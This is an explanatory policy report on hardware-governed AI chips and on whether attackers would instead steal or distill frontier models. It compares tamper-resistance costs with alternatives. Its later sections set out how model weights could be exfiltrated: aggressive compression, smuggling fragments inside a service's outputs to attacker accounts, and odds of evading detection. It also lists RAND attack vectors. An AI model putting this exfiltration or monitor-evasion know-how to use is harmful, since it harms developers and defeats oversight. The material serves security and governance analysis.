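# Stealing or Distilling AI Models Instead of Breaking Governed Chips

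## What are governed AI chips, and what would an attacker gain by breaking them?

Governed AI chips are AI processors with built-in mechanisms that enforce rules on where or how people use them, or that let an outside party check that the owner follows those rules. Most designs are still proposals, though the simplest kind, a check on which country a chip is in, is already in commercial use. Interest in them comes mostly from US export policy, which restricts sales of the best US AI chips to China. US officials have had little means of knowing where a chip ends up after the first sale.

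A rule built into a chip only matters if it still holds when the chip's owner tries to remove it. Designers therefore have to decide how much tamper resistance to pay for, meaning how much money, time and skill an attacker with physical access to the chip should need to defeat its controls. The answer depends partly on what else the attacker could spend the money on. An attacker who only wants a capable AI model might instead steal an existing one or train an imitation on its outputs (distillation).

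### Compute, weights, training and inference

The models behind today's chatbots and AI agents consist of a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with what the user types. In training, a developer finds the weights by feeding huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers after each batch to improve the outputs. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Both use compute, or processing power, which people measure either in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chips and time.

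The developer pays a large sum up front to train a model. Running the trained model, called inference, costs a small amount per answer, and the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Training produces the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

Training AI models with more compute has fairly reliably made them more capable. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to a power law that links a model's performance to its compute, data and number of weights. They report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly a million times as much compute to train as the first GPT model of 2018. When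 they wrote the paper, frontier developers typically trained models on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Why governments control the chips

That dependence gives governments a way to regulate AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. Large training runs need conspicuous buildings and power supplies, sellers can deny chips to particular buyers, and regulators can count computing operations. Unlike data and algorithms, chips can't be copied freely across borders, and a handful of companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, make the advanced ones. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so rules aimed at them affect little else.

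The US government imposed broad export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, but enforcement has been weak. Exporters check buyers against a government blacklist, which a smuggler can get round with a shell company that costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to set up. Investigators may need years to expose it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, though the exact volume is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the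 smuggling to US senators in December 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

CNAS also raises a slower problem. Chips and training methods both improve, so the hardware needed for any given capability shrinks over time, and the controls have to keep widening to restrict the same capabilities.

### Three kinds of built-in control

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, since no signal could have gone farther and come back. The owner can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the key and answering from a machine in the permitted place. Tim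 Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told Reuters that the check gives a general, country-level location.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only scheme would likely cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is less enthusiastic about the idea. It expects the cost to be feasible but non-trivial and the results to give investigators useful leads, but it also sees significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention.

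Location checks are the only kind of control now running on a large number of AI chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It does not stop a Chinese company from renting time on a chip that is in Malaysia, where it is supposed to be. The Commerce Department has separate new rules for remote access.

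Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have the Commerce Department require exporters of advanced AI chips to either track the chips' locations or monitor their inventories. Faisal reports that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package by 4 December 2026, but it was not yet law. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called its mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill only covers finding chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting it, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch.

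An expiring licence is a kind of kill switch, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for one. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, perhaps a regulator, who uses a private key to sign a licence valid only for that number and sends it back. The circuit verifies the signature and tops up a usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit cuts off logic that the chip needs to work properly. The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on. The chip stops if no new licence arrives and needs no "off" signal, so the owner cannot keep it running by hiding it in a shielded room with no internet connection. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features by licence, but Ansari lists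 off-switches for AI chips among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes.

Limits on training or networking leave the chip running but restrict what its owner can do with it. Frontier training needs thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, so one proposal would allow fast links only within a fixed group of chips. A version that Ansari describes would limit traffic beyond the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The owner could still run models and do modest training, but could not join the groups into a frontier-scale cluster. No chip on sale has such a limit, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. The limit may also be becoming less effective, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using chips on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether those methods can keep up with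 the frontier.

### What tampering costs

Tampering has a fixed cost and a per-chip cost. The fixed cost, F, covers finding a way past the control, which takes skilled people, laboratory time and expendable chips. The per-chip cost, c, covers applying the method to each chip. Unlocking n chips therefore costs F + cn in total, or F/n + c per chip.

The split between the fixed cost F and the per-chip cost c matters more than the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that F is $100 million and c is zero because the finished attack is software. Unlocking ten thousand chips then costs $10,000 per chip, and unlocking a million costs $100 per chip. If each chip also needs $20,000 of laboratory work, the cost per chip stays above $20,000 however many chips the attacker unlocks.

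Existing chips offer little resistance to someone who has physical possession of them. Their security features come from cloud computing, where they are meant to keep customers' data separate. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden their chips adequately.

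Petrie's design aims to make each chip hard to break. Each chip would carry thousands of security blocks, each independently checking for a licence and controlling some essential logic. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging nearby circuits, then repeat the work on the next chip. The blocks hold no secret key, so dismantling one chip reveals nothing that would unlock another. A block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for defences against attackers who measure the circuit's power use or disturb its voltage. The extra size seems manageable, since 10,000 blocks of twice the size would still occupy only about 1% of the chip.

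Attacks with a high fixed cost and almost no cost per chip are harder to prevent through design. A thief who copied the authoriser's private key could license every chip. A backdoor added at the factory, or a flaw in the cryptography, would appear in every copy of the block. Petrie proposes splitting keys among several parties, using different keys for different batches, imaging a sample of finished chips and mixing several block designs on each chip. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet built or attacked such a chip.

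### Who would attack, and at what scale

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier is commercial firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. Their realistic attacks are on software and logic. They could alter firmware, disguise workloads or exploit mistakes in the code that checks licences. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up sequence can, in principle, stop most of these attacks.

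The middle tier consists of well-resourced groups outside government, working from a permissive country. They can buy equipment that infers a chip's secrets from its power consumption, or that jolts the voltage just as the chip checks its licence. Ansari expects them to use physical attacks selectively, not on an industrial scale.

The most capable attackers are states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, which can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that this does not scale even for states, because working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. The greater danger from a state is a compromised supply chain, where one backdoor reaches a whole production run. Ansari gives no dollar figures for the claim about scale, which holds only if the attack has to be repeated from scratch on each chip.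 That seems true of circuit editing but not of a flaw that can be turned into a software tool.

Ansari concludes that tamper resistance does not need to be perfect. For the lower two tiers of attacker, it has to make breaking the rules more expensive than following them. For states, it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. The second requirement assumes that there are inspectors, and CNAS likewise says tamper-evident chips may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Such inspections are likely to be possible at a treaty partner's data centre but unlikely at a smuggler's.

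Petrie's main adversary, near the top of the middle tier, is a well-funded group outside government, for example a clandestine $1 billion project, with hardware expertise and a plan to unlock chips covertly and at scale. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it would not have failed if a laboratory unlocked a few dozen. Petrie's "ambitious" threat model is a state openly attacking chips in its possession. The $1 billion is the attacker's budget, not an estimate of the attack's cost, but spread over 10,000 chips it comes to $100,000 each. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be about a tenth the size of the frontier clusters that O'Gara and colleagues described.

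### Computing power or capability

A successful attack on governed chips gives the attacker ungoverned compute, meaning processing power that the chips' rules no longer constrain, but it does not give them a model. Some attackers want the compute itself. A company or state needs tens of thousands of chips to train its own frontier models, and it also needs a great many to serve a model to millions of people.

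Other attackers want what a capable model can do, such as finding a way into a protected network or helping to design a biological weapon. If they only had chips, they would still have to train a model. A developer already has the weights they want on its servers, and may be selling the model's answers to anyone with an account. Attackers who took the model would still need hardware to run it, but perhaps far less than they would need to train one. They would therefore compare the effort and expense of breaking chips with that of getting the model another way.

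## Why would a cheaper route to capability limit the value of tamper resistance?

Researchers who propose governed chips tend to compare the cost of breaking a chip with what the attacker would gain. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a chip with an extra processor that checks what the chip is doing, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They would consider it secure enough if bypassing it cost most actors more than they would gain. Ansari compares the cost of breaking the rules with the cost of following them.

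Both comparisons leave out the attacker's other options. Someone willing to pay $500 million for a capable model has no reason to spend it on breaking chips if they could steal the same model for $50 million, so making the chips harder to break would not affect them.

### The argument step by step

1. The attacker wants a particular result, such as a model that can find security flaws in software.
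2. Several routes lead to that result, and breaking governed chips is only one of them.
3. The attacker takes the cheapest route, counting delay, failure and detection as costs.
4. Once breaking chips costs more than the best alternative, raising its cost further does not change what the attacker does.

The attacker's goal largely determines how many chips they must unlock. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that an attacker would need many compromised chips to evade rules on developing new models. A few would be enough to start breaking rules on running or fine-tuning a model (adjusting it with further training). Copying a powerful model out of a protected system might take only one.

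Weight theft and distillation are the alternatives that matter most here, though attackers can also use smuggled chips, domestically made chips or computing rented abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Even if that prediction is too broad, tamper resistance has limited value against an attacker who has one cheaper alternative.

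Finding the cheapest route means accounting for failure and delay as well as the initial price. A break-in that costs $50 million per attempt and works one time in four costs $200 million per success on average, provided the attacker can keep trying. If a route takes a year longer, its cost also includes whatever the attacker would have paid to have the model a year sooner. The same adjustments apply to breaking chips, which can also fail or take too long.

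The risk of detection is greatest for routes that involve many chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors randomly test one in every 1,000 chips leaving the factory, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same arithmetic, the chance is 0.1% for a single compromised chip and above 99.99% for 10,000, though inspectors also have to recognise the tampering when they see it. An attacker who must stay hidden may therefore be unable to tamper with chips on a large scale, however much it spends. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company evading domestic rules would tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. If inspections were random, the company could either tamper in a way inspectors can't detect or tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost.

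How much this matters depends on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, to use CNAS's categories. A state that has openly left an agreement no longer needs to hide what it does to its chips.

### The useful ceiling

Training a model on unlocked chips costs the attacker

F + n(v + p) + R

Here F is the cost of developing the attack, n is the number of chips, and v is the cost of unlocking each one (written c in the previous section). Buying and running each chip costs p, and R is the research needed to train the model. Let A be the full cost of the best alternative, with delay and risk included. Breaking chips is the cheaper route as long as

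F + nv < A − np − R

The left side is the part of the attacker's cost that tamper resistance can raise, and the right side is the level beyond which raising it stops being useful. Once F + nv passes that level, the attacker switches to the alternative, and further hardening doesn't change that attacker's choice.

In an invented example, A is $600 million, n is 10,000 chips, p is $30,000 and R is $100 million. Chips and research cost $400 million before the attacker unlocks anything, so the ceiling is $200 million, or $20,000 a chip. If A falls to $450 million, the ceiling falls to $50 million, or $5,000 a chip. If A is $400 million or less, the ceiling is zero, because the attacker would not train a model even on chips with no controls. The table adds two more invented cases.

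| Case | Ceiling on F + nv | Ceiling per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (A = $600 million) | $200 million | $20,000 |
| A = $450 million | $50 million | $5,000 |
| A = $400 million or less | Zero | Zero |
| Starting case, but training needs 5,000 chips | $350 million | $70,000 |
| Starting case, but the attacker already owns the chips, so p = $5,000 | $450 million | $45,000 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to A, the cost of the alternative, because it equals A minus a large fixed cost. Reducing A by a quarter lowers the ceiling by three quarters, so a rough estimate of A gives a very rough estimate of the ceiling.

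Better training algorithms reduce n in this formula, which raises the ceiling, because training a model on broken chips becomes cheaper relative to stealing one. This assumes that the price of the alternative doesn't change, which is doubtful for distillation because it also involves training. An attacker who needs fewer chips may also find enough of them without controls. Chatham House argues that better algorithms are making hardware controls outdated.

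Attackers who already own governed chips also have a higher ceiling. A country might buy the chips legally and leave the agreement years later. By then most of the purchase price is sunk, so p shrinks to running costs plus the chips' resale value.

The ceiling applies to one attacker, and a designer usually faces several. Hardening that is wasted on a group that could steal a model instead may still matter against a company that needs the chips. Hardening can therefore remain useful up to the highest ceiling among the attackers the designer cares about.

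Some attackers will run out of money before they reach the ceiling. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant measures as those that make tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. In the starting case, an attacker with $500 million cannot afford the $600 million alternative. More than $100 million of tamper resistance makes the chips unaffordable too, so this attacker gives up. An attacker with $700 million would switch to the alternative once tamper resistance passed $200 million and would still end up with a capable model. The first outcome is much better for public safety.

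The ceiling applies to the sum of F and nv, but the split between them still matters. A high F adds little to the cost per chip for an attacker who unlocks many chips, but more for one who unlocks few. An attacker who needs only 100 chips would pay $200 million if designers reached the ceiling through F alone, but $2 million if they reached it by making each chip take $20,000 of work to unlock.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) prioritizes stopping attacks that would be cheap to repeat on thousands of chips, which means keeping v high. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's later off-switch design have the same purpose. A high F is also less durable than a high v, because whoever pays for the first attack may sell or leak the method.

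### Alternatives that also need unlocked chips

So far we have assumed that A does not depend on how hard the chips are to break. That is questionable, because a thief needs hardware to run stolen weights, and a distiller needs it to train a student model. If the only suitable hardware is governed, the attacker has to break chips to do either.

Let the alternative need m unlocked chips and cost B apart from them. Its total is B + F + m(v + p). Training a model from scratch on unlocked chips is then the cheaper route if

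(n − m)(v + p) + R < B

F cancels because the attacker pays it either way. If m equals n, v cancels too, and tamper resistance does not affect which route is cheaper, though it still raises the cost of both.

In economic terms, the two routes are substitutes if the attacker can take one instead of the other, while a stolen model and unlocked chips are complements if the attacker needs both together. In the invented example, suppose the alternative needs 1,000 chips and costs $420 million apart from them, for a total of $450 million on chips without controls. If F is $100 million and v is $50,000, training from scratch costs $1 billion and the alternative costs $600 million. The attacker still prefers the alternative, but tamper resistance has added $150 million to its cost, so someone with $500 million can no longer afford either route. That person could have taken the alternative for $450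 million if it had needed no unlocked chips.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that copying capabilities at scale "requires access to advanced chips", and that limits on chips therefore restrict illicit distillation as well as ordinary training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, because the copied models include its own Claude models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, repeats the claim but takes it from Anthropic, so it isn't independent support. The claim also covers only copying at scale, which leaves open how much a smaller attacker could do with a few chips.

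For theft, the chips may matter even before the attacker has a model to run. Petrie and Aarne suggest using their design to protect weights from outsiders and rogue employees, but warn that compromising a single device could be enough to get the weights out. A thief who stole the weights this way would pay F + v. Raising F by $100 million would add that full amount to the cost of the theft, while raising v by $50,000 would add only $50,000. Per-chip protection therefore does little against this thief, though it is very effective against someone training a frontier model.

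This assumes that the attacker cannot find m chips without controls. If they can, they pay neither F nor v on the alternative route, and the original ceiling applies again. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips from governance, and they accept that malicious actors could use small numbers of them to run and fine-tune models. They think this is tolerable because governed chips would protect the weights of powerful models, making such actors unlikely to obtain them. An insider who copied the weights some other way would undermine this argument.

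### How well real attackers fit the argument

A stolen or distilled model may be worse than the one the attacker wanted. IAPS notes that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve the student. Distillation may also help little with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. We can account for this by adding the value of the shortfall to A. If the alternative costs $450 million and the attacker would pay another $100 million to get the model it wanted instead, A is effectively $550 million and the ceiling rises from $50 million to $150 million. A distilled model that falls short of the frontier is not an alternative for an attacker who will accept only a frontier model.

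Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers have found partial substitutes for compute. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, puts their average lag behind US frontier models at about seven months since 2023. It also cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. Seven months is a short lag for a fivefold difference in compute. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain this. Chatham House gives more credit to efficient algorithms and better use of memory. The national totals don't show how much each factor contributes or how much compute distillation replaces.

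Many attackers also have more than one goal. A company that unlocks 10,000 chips can train one model, serve it to customers and then start on the next. Stolen weights give it a single model that slowly goes out of date. A must then be the cost of achieving all those goals some other way, which could be far higher than the cost of one theft. The cheapest-route argument therefore applies better to a criminal group with one goal than to a national AI industry.

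Attackers can also combine routes, which can sharply raise the ceiling on what they would spend to unlock each chip. In the earlier case, theft costs $450 million and needs no unlocked chips, so the ceiling is $5,000 a chip. If the attacker spends $50 million on distillation and this cuts the chips needed for training from 10,000 to 4,000, the combined route costs $270 million before any unlocking, with research still at $100 million. The attacker would then accept up to $180 million in tampering costs, or $45,000 a chip, before turning to theft. In this example, distillation makes the chips more worth breaking because each one contributes more to the result.

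States may care little about financial cost. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state openly assigning thousands of technical experts to find flaws in its chips. In a separate model of when a state would break an AI agreement, Aarne and Petrie leave out money. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing an unrestricted race at 0. In their example, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The state then gains by breaking the agreement only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1.

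These values are assumptions, and the result is quite sensitive to them. But the model suggests that tamper resistance affects states mainly by delaying them. If a state has to alter its chips one by one, its rivals may notice before it has gained much of a lead, whereas a firmware flaw could unlock the whole fleet almost at once. The ceiling argument also applies when the routes are measured in months instead of dollars. Raising the time needed to unlock chips from two years to three would not slow a state that could steal a suitable model in six months.

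Perhaps the biggest practical problem is that designers do not know A. It depends on AI companies' security and attackers' skills, neither of which is public, and designers have to guess it years in advance. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. The controls themselves may also change A. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

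F and v are uncertain too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and O'Gara and colleagues report that the tools for some hardware attacks are getting better and easier to obtain. A chip that costs $20,000 to unlock when it goes on sale may cost much less to unlock a few years later.

Designing for the average can be a poor response to this uncertainty. Suppose A is equally likely to be $400 million or $600 million, with the other figures as in the starting case. The average is $500 million, which gives a ceiling of $100 million. Hardening chips to that level would raise the cost of the tampering route to $500 million. If A is $600 million, the attacker would still break the chips. If A is $400 million, the attacker would never have tried to break them anyway. The hardening wouldn't change the attacker's route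 in either case, although it might stop someone with less than $500 million to spend.

Building in more tamper resistance than necessary might not cost much. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. On a $30,000 chip, 1–2% is $300 to $600, and a designer who could get strong protection for that would have little reason to work out how much is enough. At 20%, the protection would cost $6,000 a chip, or $6 billion across a million chips, and almost all of those chips would belong to owners who never meant to break the rules.

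## What does it take to steal a frontier model's weights?

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, through an intrusion, an insider or physical access. If an attacker would settle for a copy of an existing model, the cost of stealing one is one candidate for A, the cost of the alternative in the ceiling formula. The thief has to reach a copy of the weights and then get the file out before anyone notices. Reaching the weights is usually harder, because the file is small relative to the cost of making it.

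### A compact target

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. That fits on a portable drive. Transferring it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, it takes about nine days. Storing each weight in two bytes doubles these times.

RAND, a US research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a thief would choose the weights over a developer's other assets. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights contain the result of that computing and of the data and research behind it. A thief who took only the training data or the code would have to repeat the training, while one who took the weights would need only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and hardware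 to run it. RAND considers the architecture easier to steal than the weights because an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

Stolen weights also come without the provider's supervision. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that a thief may also be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model.

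The file is still large for ordinary data theft, which helps defenders. A chatbot user who receives ten pages of text a day downloads about 30 kilobytes, so one terabyte equals a day's text for 33 million such users. A server that normally sends out text would therefore show a very unusual spike in traffic if it sent its weights at full speed.

### Getting the file out unnoticed

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how much compression could help an attacker who has to send the weights out slowly. The attacker has already broken into a server and can read the unencrypted weights, and hides pieces of them in the answers that the server sends to accounts the attacker controls.

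Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by no more than about four times, because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress the model much further, accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some further training. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times this way with little loss of quality, which could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

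The study estimates the risk with a simple calculation. If the compressed file has S bits and the thief can smuggle out D bits a day, the theft takes T = S/D days. If defenders have the same chance q of noticing each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − q)^T. The study assumes a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. At the upper end of its assumptions, the thief controls 200,000 of a service's 100 million daily users and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those users receive. The table shows what these figures imply.

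| What an average user receives each day | Time for the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |

The output the service sends its users matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times as fast, because images carry far more data than text.

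The benefit of compression also depends heavily on q, the daily chance that defenders notice the theft. Brown and colleagues set it at 0.1%, which is very favourable to the thief. In the case with text and one image, the thief would then have an 89% chance of finishing undetected without compression and a 99.6% chance with it. If q were 5%, those chances would be 0.2% and 83%. Compression is therefore most useful against a laboratory with fairly good monitoring. The model doesn't account for the chance of detection rising as the thief sends more data, or for the computing work of compressing the weights on the victim's servers, which defenders might also spot.

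The evidence for the compression is weaker than the headline range suggests. The main tests used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The smaller one originally scored 56.5% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. At 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the original size, it scored 54.9% after repair training. At 0.58 bits, close to the 32-fold compression in the table, it scored 48.4%. The 7-billion-weight model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training.

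The figure of 100 times or more comes from a model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues measured how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, but did not fully test how well the compressed model worked. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so a frontier model might tolerate compression better than the small ones did. Compressing a frontier model 100-fold has not been shown to work, but 14-fold seems plausible and would cut the 118 days to about eight and a half.

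The study tests three defences:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training to make the weights look more random raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%.
- **Changing the weights while the theft is under way.** The defender regularly transforms the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a cheap way round this for a single layer of a model, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.
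- **Watermarking.** The defender hides a code in the weights that records where and when that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second for one layer, and the code survived further training. Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

They favour the watermark because it is cheap and effective. It helps a company prove that a model is stolen and find out where the breach happened, but it doesn't prevent the theft. It might deter a firm that wants to sell the model openly, but not an intelligence agency that keeps it secret. A strict limit on how much data can leave the server would do more to stop the theft itself. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

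### Ways in, and who could use them

Brown and colleagues assume the attacker is already inside. RAND's 2024 report is still the standard reference on how attackers break in. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated networks and private communications, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real targets of some kind.

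These vectors are often independent, so a strong defense against one does not make up for a weak defense against another. A laboratory might guard its main servers extremely well and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can commit to a single operation. The figures are rough upper limits for each class.

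| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
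| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

Insiders may have almost no money, but they are in OC3 because their access makes up for it. Defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a large criminal group. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen.

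For most attackers, the budget column is a poor estimate of the price of a theft, and therefore of A. The $10 million for an OC4 operation comes on top of "vast infrastructure" and state powers such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, so a private group with $10 million could not simply buy the same operation. For a state that already has these things, the cost of one more theft may be well below the full cost of the tools, because it can reuse the same software flaws against many targets. RAND says that the most cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Even if each operation had a modest chance of success, repeated attempts would give a state a much better chance.

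AI may be making the classes less distinct. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If that is right, a small team could now do some of what RAND thought would take 100 people. But AI doesn't give that team legal cover or a recruit inside the company, and it can help defenders find their own weaknesses first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting AI research, keeps the five classes unchanged.

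### What each security level should withstand

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level (SL). A laboratory at SL3, for example, should be able to stop OC3 attackers.

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Two-step login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
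| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

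RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, but that an SL5 system can only "plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a problem for AI companies because they make their money by connecting models to the internet.

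SL3 is a large step up from SL2 because SL2 does not cover insiders. SL4 is another large step, where the laboratory can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. One SL4 measure is confidential computing, a chip feature that protects the weights while the model is running.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because they disagree so much, any estimate of what it would cost a leading state to steal a well-guarded model is very uncertain.

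### Where the laboratories stand

Leading AI companies publish policies on how they will protect dangerous models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The policies mostly show what companies aim for. A company that aims for SL3 may be above or below it in practice, and outsiders can do little to check.

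Google uses RAND's levels most directly, though it adopts their goals and not RAND's specific measures. It recommends "SL2+" for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SL2+ adds measures to SL2, such as background checks and realistic practice attacks, to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Google recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully replace its own AI research teams. It says its actual security may commonly exceed these minimums.

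Google gives different reasons for stopping at SL2+ depending on the risk. It accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but argues that automated defences could reduce the harm from a theft and that higher security would slow innovation too much. For biological and similar weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be capable of an OC3-level theft. This seems reasonable if those people have to steal the model themselves, but it is less reassuring if a more capable thief sells the weights or posts them online, since they would then need no hacking skill.

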